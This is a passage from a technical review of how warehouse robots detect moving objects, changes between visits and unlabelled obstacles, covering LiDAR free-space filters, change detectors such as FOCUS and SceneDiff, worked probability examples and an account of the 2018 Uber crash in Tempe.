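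A LiDAR with few beams may measure the same spot in only a few of the 30 scans. GeLiFiSH therefore also keeps a voxel memory, which counts how often each 0.25 m voxel is observed to be free over a longer period. Each new observation of a voxel reduces the weight of the older ones by 3%, so an observation loses half its weight after about 23 more. Evidence about voxels the robot seldom sees therefore lasts longer.

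The filter then groups neighbouring points that are at least 0.3 m above the ground and labels the whole group as moving if seeds make up at least 30% of it. A walking person whose hand touches a rack can therefore be labelled as moving, hand included, even though no beam ever passed through the space beside the rack. A tree with a few stray seeds among its leaves is still labelled static. The height limit suits roads better than warehouses, where the empty forks of a forklift can stick out well below 0.3 m.

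GeLiFiSH labels each scan when it arrives and again ten scans later, because a vehicle driving away hides the space it is about to enter. Suppose the back of a forklift is 12 m from the robot now and was 10 m away a second ago. The forklift was then blocking every beam towards the 12 m mark, so no earlier scan showed that spot empty unless the robot had watched the aisle before the forklift arrived. A second from now, if the forklift has moved on, beams will pass through the spot and the filter can correct the label. If it has parked there, the beams will still hit it. The correction comes too late to help with braking, but it keeps the moving forklift out of the map.

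### Learned detectors and cameras

Other systems learn to recognise motion from scans in which people have labelled every moving point. Researchers call this task moving object segmentation. *MVSTF* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) turns LiDAR scans into images from the sensor's viewpoint and from above, and trains a network on the differences between the current scan and earlier ones. On the hidden test scenes of SemanticKITTI, a set of recordings from a car in Germany, it reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 77.6%, compared with 54.5% for LMNet, an earlier network. In the validation scenes, MVSTF had an IoU of 82% beyond 50 m, where LMNet found no moving points.

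The most accurate version of MVSTF needs about 239 milliseconds to process each scan on a desktop graphics card, longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans. A faster version takes 95 milliseconds, but its accuracy on the validation scenes drops from about 85% to 79%.

Learned detectors can also do badly when the sensor changes. Stathoulopoulos and Nikolakopoulos compared four systems on HeLiMOS, a dataset recorded with four LiDARs on the same vehicle. MapMOS and 4DMOS are networks trained on data from a 64-beam LiDAR, while HMM-MOS and GeLiFiSH need no training. The table shows IoU in per cent for labels issued immediately.

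| LiDAR | MapMOS | 4DMOS | HMM-MOS | GeLiFiSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouster, 128 beams | 81.8 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 65.2 |
| Aeva | 66.5 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 64.0 |
| Livox Avia | 58.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Velodyne, 16 beams | 13.2 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 43.1 |
| Mean | 54.9 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 56.7 |

On the 16-beam sensor, 98% of the points MapMOS labelled as moving were moving, but it found only 13.2% of all moving points. An engineer who checked only those detections would think it worked well. On a SemanticKITTI sequence recorded with the sensor it was trained on, MapMOS scored 76.7% and GeLiFiSH 38.4%. The comparison also favours GeLiFiSH and HMM-MOS in one respect, because they received the vehicle's true position while the two networks had to estimate it. The delayed labels raised GeLiFiSH's mean score to 61.6% and its score on the 16-beam sensor to 55.9%.

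Lack of training data for the sensor explains only part of the drop, because HMM-MOS needs no training and did just as badly with 16 beams. *Breaking the Static Assumption* (Chen, Le Gentil and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem for Dynablox on HeLiMOS. Dynablox labelled about 97% of static points correctly with both sensors, but the share of moving points it found fell from 72% with 128 beams to 32% with 16. A buyer who chooses a cheaper LiDAR should therefore repeat the tests with that LiDAR, whichever method the robot uses.

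A camera can supply information that a sparse scan lacks, but it captures only what is in its field of view, and the detector that processes its images can usually recognize only a fixed set of object classes. LV-DOT missed the quadcopter because it was outside the detector's set of classes and because the system's LiDAR filters are tuned for person-sized objects.

The navigation system from Li, Xue and colleagues uses its LiDAR and surround cameras to check each other. It groups the LiDAR points and treats long, straight groups as walls and round ones as possible moving objects. It keeps a possible moving object only if enough of its points fall inside the outline of a person in the camera image. If the camera shows a person whom the LiDAR has merged with a nearby wall, the system adds that person. The detector was trained only on people, so a rolling drum would fail the check. The drum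 would still appear in the occupancy grid, but with no velocity.

The whole system was tested in a simulated hospital and warehouse where people walked fixed routes and never avoided the robot. The robot reached its goal in all 40 runs. It collided with a person in 18 of 215 encounters (8.4%), but in none of the 21 encounters in the warehouse. The other four controllers compared had collision rates between 6.4% and 15.9%, so the system's main benefit was that the robot reached its goal more often.

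### Where the free-space rule fails

The rule doesn't work in space the robot has never seen. A person who steps out from behind the end of a rack is at first in space that no beam has crossed, so the robot flags them only when they reach space it has already marked as free. An engineer will notice that the robot flags these moving objects late, and always at the edge of a hidden area.

Designers must decide how to treat unseen space for each use of a map. *T-ConSG* (2026), a system that records how construction sites change, keeps a map of all ground that has ever been free. Gaps in that map may be occupied or poorly observed, so the system doesn't treat them as obstacles without further evidence. That is reasonable for a record of building work, but a robot choosing its speed at the end of a rack should assume that a gap may hide a person.

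Glass can give contradictory readings. A pane can let a beam through, so the robot records the spot as empty. From another angle, the same pane may reflect the beam, and the robot then finds a surface in space it had recorded as empty. This looks like a flat patch of motion that comes and goes as the robot drives by but never changes place. A mirror-like surface can also make a real person appear a second time, behind a wall.

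Leaves cause similar errors because some beams hit them and others pass between them. Wire mesh and hanging plastic strips could have the same effect in a warehouse. Rached and colleagues found that thin surfaces caused false detections in STORM. Requiring a minimum share of seeds, as GeLiFiSH does, removes many of these false detections but may also remove a real object that has few seeds.

The rule also counts a parked forklift as fixed, so the robot may use it as a landmark. GeLiFiSH drops such landmarks when beams pass through where the landmarks used to be. With its published settings, the filter deletes a well-established landmark after 34 such scans, or 3.4 seconds at 10 scans a second. The rule can't detect semi-static changes, such as the forklift leaving while the robot is away.

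Position error is the easiest to notice. If the robot misjudges its heading by 1 degree, a wall 20 m away shifts by 0.35 m in the map, nearly two voxels. Long stretches of wall then appear to move together, with the furthest parts moving most, whereas a person appears as a compact cluster that moves independently. A monitor could use this difference to detect that the robot has lost its position, instead of mistakenly reporting a crowd of people.

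### How moving things corrupt the robot's position

Moving objects can also cause the position error. A robot estimates its motion by finding the shift and rotation that best fit each new scan to the map, a calculation called registration. It usually combines the result with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, in a method called LiDAR-inertial odometry. If a train of carts fills most of the view and rolls past at 1 m/s, the best fit may treat the carts as stationary and the robot as moving backwards.

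Chen and colleagues point out that removing the carts before registration is circular, because the robot needs its position to work out which points moved, and finding that position depends on knowing which points to leave out. Their method solves both problems together. It guesses the position, labels the moving points on that basis, recalculates the position without them, and repeats until the answer settles.

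To label the points, it treats time as a fourth dimension. If the robot plots the last two seconds of scans with time as an extra axis, a fixed wall extends straight along that axis, while a moving surface slants. The slant shows in the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. For a normal with spatial parts a, b, c and a time part d,

d = −(a × v_x + b × v_y + c × v_z)

where v_x, v_y and v_z are the parts of the surface's velocity. A fixed surface has d = 0. The method rejects points whose d is too large, and Chen and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a threshold. With metres and seconds as units, that corresponds to a surface moving towards or away from its own front at about 0.1 m/s.

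The equation also implies that a flat surface looks fixed when it moves parallel to itself. If a long trailer drives past lengthwise, the sum is zero for its flat side, so only the front and back of the trailer appear to move.

The benefit depends on the surroundings. In streets with many buildings, Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage, because ordinary registration discards most moving points as outliers. In three park recordings where moving objects dominated the view, FAST-LIO2, which assumes a static world, had average position errors of 12.4, 28.3 and 17.0 m, compared with 0.8, 1.8 and 3.0 m for the new method. On a recording with few distinct fixed features, the error was 35.8 m when the method ignored motion, 0.60 m when it removed moving points first and 0.46 m when it solved both problems together, so removing the moving points accounted for most of the gain. A warehouse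 aisle with long, uniform racks and several forklifts may resemble this recording more than the streets.

When Zhou and colleagues used MVSTF to remove moving points from the road data given to SuMa++, a LiDAR mapping system, its drift fell from 1.37% to 0.88% of the distance travelled. This seems to conflict with the finding of Chen and colleagues about streets. One possible reason is that SuMa++ has no inertial sensor as a backup. Zhou and colleagues also processed each recording twice and used positions from the first pass to find the moving points in the second, which a robot can't do while it is driving.

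Newly seen surfaces are a problem for this approach too. A wall that has just come into view has no history, so its normal may slant even though the wall is still, and the robot may discard a useful landmark. *Dynamic-LIVO* (Zhang, Ahiwe and colleagues, 2026) labels such points "unknown" until there are 20 close neighbours spread over at least three time intervals. The system retries up to six times as new scans arrive, and leaves the point out of the map if it still can't classify it. It also uses the labels to filter camera images. If a LiDAR point on a moving forklift falls in an image patch, the system ignores that patch when it estimates its position, so that the forklift's movement doesn't distort the estimate.

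## Finding what has changed since the last visit

If someone moves a pallet into an aisle while a robot is charging, the robot's scans never show the pallet moving. To detect a semi-static change like this, the robot has to compare its current readings with a record from an earlier visit. The two will always differ somewhat, even if nothing has been moved.

### Why an unchanged aisle can look different

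*SceneDiff* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists viewpoint, lighting and occlusion as common reasons why objects falsely appear to have changed. Suppose the robot drove down the aisle from the north yesterday morning and enters from the south this evening. It now sees the other side of each crate, under lamps instead of daylight, and a parked trolley hides part of the lowest shelf.

Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position have the same effect. A heading error of 1 degree moves a wall 20 m away by 0.35 m on the map, which can look much like the pallet's half-metre shift from the far end of the aisle. At 5 m the error is only about 9 cm, so the robot should get closer before it decides.

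Depth readings help a robot tell whether an object has gone or is only hidden. Suppose the stored map places a crate 2 m from the camera. A reading of 3.5 m in that direction is free-space evidence that the crate has gone, because the camera can see past where it stood. A reading of 1 m means something nearer is blocking the view, and the crate may still be there. A reading of 2 m shows that something occupies the crate's place, but it could be a different crate.

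### From persistence filters to maps of objects

A single reading can be wrong, so the robot needs to accumulate evidence. Rosen and colleagues introduced the persistence filter to do this. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) describes it as a recursive Bayesian estimate of how long a feature of the map survives. The designer supplies a prior for the survival time, the rate at which the detector misses features that are present, and the rate at which it reports features that are absent.

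Suppose pallets stay put for two days on average and leave at a constant rate. After 12 hours without a look, the chance that a given pallet is still there is about 0.78. The detector misses 20% of pallets that are there and reports a pallet in 5% of empty places. If the robot looks once and detects nothing, the chance becomes

0.78 × 0.20 / (0.78 × 0.20 + 0.22 × 0.95) ≈ 0.43

A second independent failure to detect the pallet lowers the probability that it is still there to about 0.14. The map can therefore store this probability, which falls with time and with each failed detection, instead of marking the pallet as present or absent.

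The original filter models a single disappearance, so it suits a pallet that is removed for good but not a forklift that returns to its bay every evening. *Perpetua* (2025) adds an emergence filter for features that reappear, and combines the two filters to predict when a feature will disappear and reappear. HiPer, the system in *Which Objects Stay?*, learns a separate survival rate for each object as it runs, starting from a prior based on the object's appearance.

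*POCD* (Qian, Chatrath and colleagues, 2022) estimates change for whole objects. The system stores surfaces as a truncated signed distance function (TSDF), a voxel distance map that Dynablox also uses. For each object, it keeps a stationarity score, which estimates whether the object has stayed put, and a measure of how far the TSDF has changed. A Bayesian rule updates both from the object's geometry and label. Qian and colleagues warn that a robot can get lost if it doesn't detect changes, and they recorded a warehouse dataset, TorWIC, to test their method.

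*Khronos* (2024) handles both short-term motion and long-term change in one real-time system. It maps the scene's past as well as its present, and it distinguishes four causes of conflicting readings: sensor noise, errors in the robot's estimated position, moving objects and lasting changes.

Both systems rely largely on geometry. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOCUS* that geometry works well when someone adds, removes or shifts an object but becomes ambiguous when someone swaps it for a similar one. Two cardboard boxes of the same size may differ only in a "fragile" label or an open lid.

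### How FOCUS detects a swapped crate

FOCUS maintains three probabilities for every object on its map: that the object is still there, that a similar object has taken its place, and that the place is now empty. It detects new objects separately, and treats a moved object as a removal from the old position and a new object at the new one.

Two measurements update these probabilities. The first is the depth residual, the median over the object's pixels of

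expected depth − measured depth

If the map predicts a crate at 2 m and the camera measures the wall at 3.5 m, the residual is −1.5 m, which indicates removal. If the crate or a same-sized replacement is there, the residual is close to zero. If the pallet is 1.2 m wide and slides 0.5 m sideways, it still covers more than half of its old place, so the median residual could stay near zero even though the pallet has moved.

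The second measurement is the appearance residual. During the first visit, FOCUS builds a 3D Gaussian splatting model, which represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. From this model it can render the view expected from the camera's current position if nothing has changed, even if the robot has no old photograph from that spot. The residual is 1 minus the average similarity between the rendered and real images of the object.

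A dimmer lamp makes every object look different. FOCUS therefore subtracts the median excess residual of all visible objects from each object's own. If the median in the aisle is 0.1 and the crate's excess is 0.3, the crate's corrected excess is 0.2. Without this correction, scores in the tests fell by 0.10 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

FOCUS learns what residuals an unchanged object produces by replaying the first recording as though the robot had come back. Nothing can have changed, so all the residuals come from rendering errors and sensor noise. FOCUS uses every other frame to estimate each object's normal residual and spread, and the remaining frames to set the alarm threshold, so nobody has to label any data. But the replay follows the same route in the same light, so it can't show how much an unchanged crate will appear to differ on a later visit.

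FOCUS also assumes that nothing moves during a visit, so in a working aisle another component has to filter out people and forklifts first. Even then, a worker might lift the crate out to check a label and put it back while the robot is observing it. Once FOCUS has declared a change, it permanently rules out "persisted", so it could record the same crate as a replacement.

### One update, worked through

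Suppose the robot returns to the crate with prior probabilities of 0.90 for persisted, 0.07 for replaced and 0.03 for removed. In each frame, the appearance residual is four times as likely if the crate has changed as if it has not. The depth residual is near zero, which is 20 times less likely if the crate has gone. For each state, the robot multiplies the prior by both factors:

- Persisted: 0.90 × 1 × 1 = 0.90
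- Replaced: 0.07 × 4 × 1 = 0.28
- Removed: 0.03 × 4 × 1/20 = 0.006

These add up to 1.186. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.76 that the crate persisted, 0.24 that it was replaced and 0.005 that it was removed, so after one frame the crate has most likely stayed.

If three frames independently give the same readings, the robot applies each factor three times. The value for "replaced" becomes 0.07 × 4³ = 4.48, and its probability rises to 0.83.

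But the three frames may come from one camera position, a fraction of a second apart. If a reflection on the crate spoils the first comparison, it spoils the other two as well, and the robot has really learned only one thing. FOCUS therefore sorts views by their direction from the object. The nth frame in the same group gets the weight

w = √n − √(n − 1)

which serves as an exponent on the likelihoods. The first three weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.32. They add up to √3, or about 1.73, so the appearance factor is 4^1.73 ≈ 11 instead of 64.

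| State | Before | After one frame | After three independent frames | After three near-identical frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persisted | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Replaced | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Removed | 0.03 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

A robot that raises an alarm once change is more likely than not would do so after three independent frames, but not after three nearly identical ones. It would need nine frames from the same direction to match three independent ones, so a robot in front of the crate gets more evidence by moving sideways than by waiting.

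The discount only slows the build-up of a repeated error. A hundred frames from one direction still count as ten, and 4¹⁰ is more than a million. FOCUS also limits how much any one frame can contribute and moves the probabilities slightly back towards the prior between frames, but the example leaves out both safeguards.

### Tests in simulated and real warehouses

Xu and colleagues compared FOCUS with two other systems in simulations of a small and a large warehouse. Perceive-Semantix, from *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?*, extends POCD by comparing object meanings. DynamicGSG also renders expected views, but it deletes an object as soon as the similarity in a single frame falls below a fixed threshold. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of objects wrongly flagged on a visit when nothing had changed.

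| Test | Perceive-Semantix | DynamicGSG | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small warehouse, replaced (F1) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Small warehouse, removed (F1) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Large warehouse, replaced (F1) | 0.12 | Ran out of memory | 0.50 |
| Large warehouse, removed (F1) | 0.10 | Ran out of memory | 0.53 |
| Small warehouse, false alarms with no change | 33.8% | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Large warehouse, false alarms with no change | 14.6% | Ran out of memory | 3.2% |

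The headline improvement, from 0.20 to 0.84, comes from the small warehouse, where FOCUS found all 27 replaced objects. In the large warehouse it found 56 of 82, and about six in ten of its detections on that visit were wrong. An inventory team could still use these detections to decide which shelves to check, but would waste many trips.

Some of the false alarms come from FOCUS's own corrections. When it deletes a crate from the map, the camera can see a side of the next crate that the first visit never recorded. The rendered view is then wrong there, and FOCUS may flag that crate too. In the large warehouse, a version that didn't edit the map scored 0.58 on removed surfaces, compared with 0.51 for the version that edited as it went. An operator who needs the corrected map only for the next trip could wait until the end of the visit to make the edits.

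The real-world test used four TorWIC scenarios in which people had removed boxes or fences. F1 scores were calculated over voxels instead of objects. FOCUS scored between 0.75 and 0.85 without manual parameter tuning. Perceive-Semantix scored between 0.01 and 0.73, with its worst result coming from a fence that it treated as background and never updated. None of these scenarios included a replacement, so the evidence for FOCUS's main feature still comes only from simulation.

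FOCUS takes 0.73 seconds to process each frame on a high-end desktop graphics card. At 1.5 m/s, the robot drives 3.3 m while FOCUS processes three frames, so it can't rely on FOCUS to brake for the pallet, but it can use it to check the crate before the arm moves.

### Comparing two videos without a stored 3D map

Other methods compare images from two visits and don't need a 3D map built beforehand. SceneDiff takes a video from each visit and uses pretrained networks to estimate camera positions and depths and to divide the images into regions. It then compares the regions that appear in both videos. If an object from the first video should be 2 m away and the depth estimated from the second video is greater, the object has probably gone. If the estimated depth is smaller, the result is inconclusive, because the nearer surface may be new or may just be blocking the view. To find new objects,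 SceneDiff swaps the videos and applies the same rule, since an added object looks like a removed one when the order is reversed.

Wu and colleagues collected 350 pairs of real videos with 1,009 changed objects, using 100 pairs for tuning and the other 250 for testing. They measured average precision for objects matched across a whole scene, a score that is higher when a detector ranks real changes above false ones. SceneDiff scored 22.8% on the varied scenes and 10.6% on cluttered kitchens, and no other method exceeded 5.3%. They also gave both videos to Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from 2025. In the varied scenes, it made 1,837 guesses and correctly named 113 of the 369 changed objects. A robot that acted on such a list would mostly respond to changes that had not happened, though newer models may do better.

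One example in SceneDiff can't be solved from images alone. Someone moves the second of several identical cans to a new place and puts the third can where the second was. The result looks exactly as if only the third can had moved, and SceneDiff reports this simpler explanation. Identical crates that hold different goods can cause the same problem, and then the robot needs a barcode, a scale or some other way to identify each crate.

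*VSCD* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) also does without explicit 3D reconstruction. Its network, VSCDNet, takes an old and a new video recorded along different routes, finds the old frames that best match each new one, and marks the pixels that changed. It was trained on simulated scenes from a dataset of more than 1.1 million frames. Its average F1 per frame was 36.6% on simulated videos and 25.4% on eight pairs of real ones, compared with 29.5% and 17.3% for the next best method. The labels for the real videos are approximate, partly because a missing object leaves no pixels to mark, so the team had to record a third video with all the objects present and transfer their outlines.

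The network did worst on small changes. In real frames where less than 2.7% of the image had changed, it detected 73% of the changed pixels on average, but only about 15% of the pixels it marked had actually changed. Plastic wrap several metres away would be a change of this size.

Yoon and Kim also ran the network on recordings from a Stretch 3, a mobile robot with an arm. In a surveillance test, someone opened a door, added an object or took one away between recordings. The system's hit rate for identifying the frames that showed the event was 62.1%. In another test, it had to learn four new objects over several recordings, and at the end it classified two correctly. Yoon and Kim advise treating the output as an aid, not as the sole basis for a decision where safety is involved.

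They also helped develop *ARGOS*, a change detector unrelated to the safety-audit work of the same name mentioned earlier. It builds on a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. It compares that network's internal features for the two visits, together with information about the cameras' positions, so that it can learn to distinguish an empty place from a hidden one. The table shows its IoU for changed pixels, in per cent, on the SceneDiff videos and on 19 new pairs of real videos.

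| Detector | SceneDiff videos | New real videos |
|---|---|---|
| VSCDNet, fine-tuned on real data | 20.7 | 9.0 |
| SceneDiff, no training | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| Argos, simulated training only | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Argos, all training data | 62.5 | 47.7 |

With simulated training alone, Argos did no better than SceneDiff on the new videos. Argos scored highest on videos from the same collection as some of its training data, so its score in an unfamiliar building would probably be closer to the 47.7%, or lower.

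The team also connected Argos to a mapping system and streamed images to it from a mobile robot. The network takes 0.59 seconds for 64 images, but the robot completed a new piece of map only every 8.2 seconds on average, and the change report for each piece took another 6.9 seconds. A change captured at the start of a piece could therefore take 15 seconds to reach the map, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel more than 22 m.

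Argos couldn't align a scene at noon with the same scene at night, so it failed to compare them. It also didn't detect that a battery and a marker were missing until the camera came closer. Because it marks pixels without grouping them into objects, it can't report that an object has moved.

### When to delete, keep or doubt a map entry

After finding a difference, the robot has to decide how to update its map. Deleting too much removes racks and walls that it needs for navigation, while deleting too little fills the map with things that left long ago. In *MTD-Map*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors when removing moving objects from LiDAR maps. On one recording, a cautious method kept 99% of the fixed points but removed only 6% of the moving ones. An aggressive method removed nearly all the moving points but lost 17% of the fixed ones. MTD-Map kept about 95% of the fixed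 points and removed about 95% of the moving ones.

MTD-Map stores four values for each voxel: its current probability of being occupied (p), a slow-moving long-term average (π), a stability score, and the time of the last reading. Before each new reading, it predicts the occupancy as

p̂ = w × p + (1 − w) × π, with w = 1 / (1 + Δt / τ)²

Here Δt is the time since the last reading and τ is a time constant that grows with stability. When Δt equals τ, w is 0.25, so the long-term average counts three times as much as the last known state. Stability rises when the reading matches the prediction and falls when it does not. A rack that has matched for weeks therefore stays in the map even if a few beams fail to detect it. After a long gap between visits, the system relies on π for voxels that were usually occupied and on p for the others.

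The system also gives each voxel a score between −1 and 1, whose sign shows whether something appeared or disappeared. In a car park, its F1 score was 0.64 for things that had appeared and 0.76 for things that had disappeared, compared with 0.27 and 0.56 for ELite, an earlier system. ELite often missed the middle of a car that had left. The test covered one pair of visits, and Kim and colleagues labelled the changes themselves.

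*T-ConSG* waits for repeated confirmation before it edits anything. It records which cells have ever been free and which have ever held something static. A cell in both records is a possible change. If current readings show a surface there, the system adds to its count for an installation, and if they show none, it adds to its count for a removal. It accepts the change only once the count passes a threshold and the affected area has kept its shape for several updates. In each of five simulated trials, one wall section was removed and another installed while the robot was elsewhere. The system classified all ten changes correctly, with no false reports. Walls are large and easy to confirm, so these trials are weak evidence of how well it would detect smaller objects such as pallets.

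T-ConSG then works out which places the robot can still reach. When a new wall cut off an object in the simulation, the system removed the link between that object and the robot's floor area.

A warehouse robot could combine these ideas in rules such as the following:

| What the robot observes | What it does with the map |
|---|---|
| Lines of sight from several directions pass through the crate's old place | Deletes the crate |
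| Something nearer hides the crate | Keeps the crate and the time of its last sighting |
| Nobody has looked for longer than such crates usually stay | Keeps the crate but marks it uncertain |
| A surface appears in a place that used to be empty | Adds an obstacle at once and confirms later whether it is lasting |
| The place is full but looks different | Keeps the obstacle and marks its identity uncertain |

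### Which errors are dangerous

Under these rules, the robot adds obstacles to its map quickly and removes them slowly because missing an obstacle is more dangerous than keeping one that has gone. If the map still shows a pallet that has gone, the robot takes a detour or stops unnecessarily, but if a pallet is missing from the map, the robot may plan a route through it. Its live sensors should catch the mistake if they detect the pallet in time, but an empty pallet can lie below the beam of a scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor. When the robot swings its arm backwards, its planner may have only the map to use.

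Outdated map entries can also create danger indirectly. A robot that estimates its position from a pallet that has since been moved may pass too close to a rack, even if the map shows the rack in the right place.

Confusing one crate with another usually makes only the inventory wrong, because both fill the same space and the robot steers around either. Most of FOCUS's false alarms are of this kind. After FOCUS declares a change, it clears the object's place in its map and rebuilds it from recent images, so a crate that never left should reappear as an obstacle under a new identity. The mistake becomes a physical risk when the robot picks up the crate, because a grip planned for a 10 kg crate may fail if the replacement weighs 30 kg.

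When the heavier box is on top of the crate, FOCUS should record the box as a new object and the crate as persisted, and both entries would be correct. That is enough for an inventory system, but the robot would still pull the crate out from under the box.

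## Detecting objects the system has no label for

A robot that compares its surroundings with a stored map can record a new obstacle without knowing what it is, as long as its sensors pick up a surface there. Depth readings of the plastic wrap on the warehouse floor may show only bare concrete. The robot then depends on its camera and on a detector whose labels cover pallets, people and floor markings but not plastic wrap.

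### What a closed label set does to a novel object

A detector typically proposes many regions in an image, scores each region for every class, and reports the regions whose best score passes a threshold. This can fail on the plastic wrap in three ways. The best score may fall below the threshold, so the detector reports nothing. The detector may classify the wrap as background, the class for everything the trainers left unlabelled. If unlabelled wrap appeared in the training images, training reinforced that answer. Or the detector may report the wrap as a floor marking with high confidence.

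The high confidence comes from the way many networks compute probabilities. The network produces a raw score z, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

The probabilities for the classes on the list always add up to 1, so if the list has no entry for "none of these", all of the probability goes to the known classes. Wrap that looks only slightly like a floor marking can still get a probability of 0.99 for "floor marking" if it looks even less like anything else on the list.

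Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, ran two image classifiers on objects from dashcam videos. The first used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and labelled pedestrians as bulletproof vests. The second used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, and classified 2% of the objects as sharks and 1.9% as seals. It also labelled small or dimly lit vehicles "tank" or "cloud" so often that the team added both labels to its list of harmless traffic. As a result, the system could treat a cloud of smoke on the road as harmless traffic.

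### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. Using the software's records, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

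| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
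| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. That left it with a single position, which gives no velocity, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software combined that history with the label's usual goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle is to follow its lane. Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had some history but still predicted that she would move along the road when she was walking across it.

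The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* concludes that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

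The label set included pedestrians, so a woman pushing a bicycle was not strictly a novel object. But the software also had a label for unknown things, and it assumed that anything with that label would not move. An engineer who adds an "unknown" class to a detector must therefore also decide how the planner should treat objects in that class. At a minimum, the robot should track the motion of unlabelled objects, for example with free-space evidence.

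The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

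The limits were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of change. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash and needed about 42 m to stop within those limits, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, it had about 22 m and needed about 40 m, so braking could only have reduced the force of the impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could not prevent a collision, and raised the limit on the rate of change to 20 m/s³. With those changes and no lag in the brakes, braking from 1.2 seconds before the crash would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

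Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that this version would have labelled the woman correctly from 88 m away and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the new version included other changes, the result doesn't show how much the tracking fix contributed.

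### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

Some systems keep the closed label set and add an anomaly score to each pixel or LiDAR point. The robot raises an alarm wherever the score passes a threshold. Two common scores use the logits that the network has already computed:

- Maximum softmax: U = 1 − max p_c
- Energy: U = −log Σ exp(z_c)

A higher U means the point is more likely to belong to an unknown object. The network might, for instance, have labels only for crates, pallets and floor markings.

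| Object | Logits (crate, pallet, marking) | Largest probability | Maximum softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 10, 5, 2 | 0.99 | 0.007 | −10.0 |
| Tarpaulin | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | −2.9 |
| Plastic wrap | −5, −2, 3 | 0.99 | 0.007 | −3.0 |

Both scores separate the tarpaulin from the crate, but only the energy score separates the wrap from the crate. The wrap and the crate have the same maximum softmax score because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on how large the logits are. In real tests, however, energy is not always the better score.

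Neither score can flag a novel object whose logits look just like those of a known one. Rare but harmless views of known objects, such as a crate under a broken lamp, can also get high scores.

### Finding objects without naming them

A class-agnostic detector learns a single class, "object". Engineers merge all the labels in the training data, and the network learns features that most objects share, such as a closed outline and contrast with the surroundings. For each region it outputs an objectness score o between 0 and 1. One simple rule for finding novel objects is to compute

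U = o × (1 − max p_c)

where p_c is the probability that the region belongs to known class c. A region with an objectness of 0.8 and a best known-class probability of 0.2 scores 0.64. If the classifier wrongly assigns it a probability of 0.99, the score falls to 0.008 and the robot misses the object. A cautious robot can use o alone and treat every object as an obstacle, whatever its label.

The detector learns what an object looks like from the things people chose to label. If brooms appeared in the training images without labels, the network learned to ignore them. Spilled powder and smoke may also get low scores because they have no clear outline.

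Geometry needs no examples of objects at all. The robot fits a plane to the floor and computes the height of each measured point above it:

h = n · x + d

Here x is the point's position relative to the sensor, n is a vector of length 1 that points straight up from the floor, and d is the sensor's height. With a threshold of 5 cm, the robot treats a pallet as an obstacle even if it has never seen one, but it misses a sheet of wrap that rises only 1 cm. Lowering the threshold to 1 cm doesn't help much if the readings are off by 2 cm, because bare floor would trigger alarms too. Standing water looks level or returns no reading. Holes need their own rule because their height is negative. Geometry also can't distinguish a concrete block from an empty plastic bag, so the robot may brake hard for either.

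### Searching for text descriptions

An open-vocabulary detector converts each text prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same for each region of the image. Training on images with captions places matching text and images close together. At run time, the detector compares a region's vector v with a prompt's vector t:

similarity = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

The detector reports a region of the image if its similarity to a text prompt passes a threshold. If the only prompts are "plastic sheet", "broom" and "cardboard", it won't report a loose cable. A general prompt such as "dangerous object" covers more, but captions rarely describe objects that way, so the matches may be poor.

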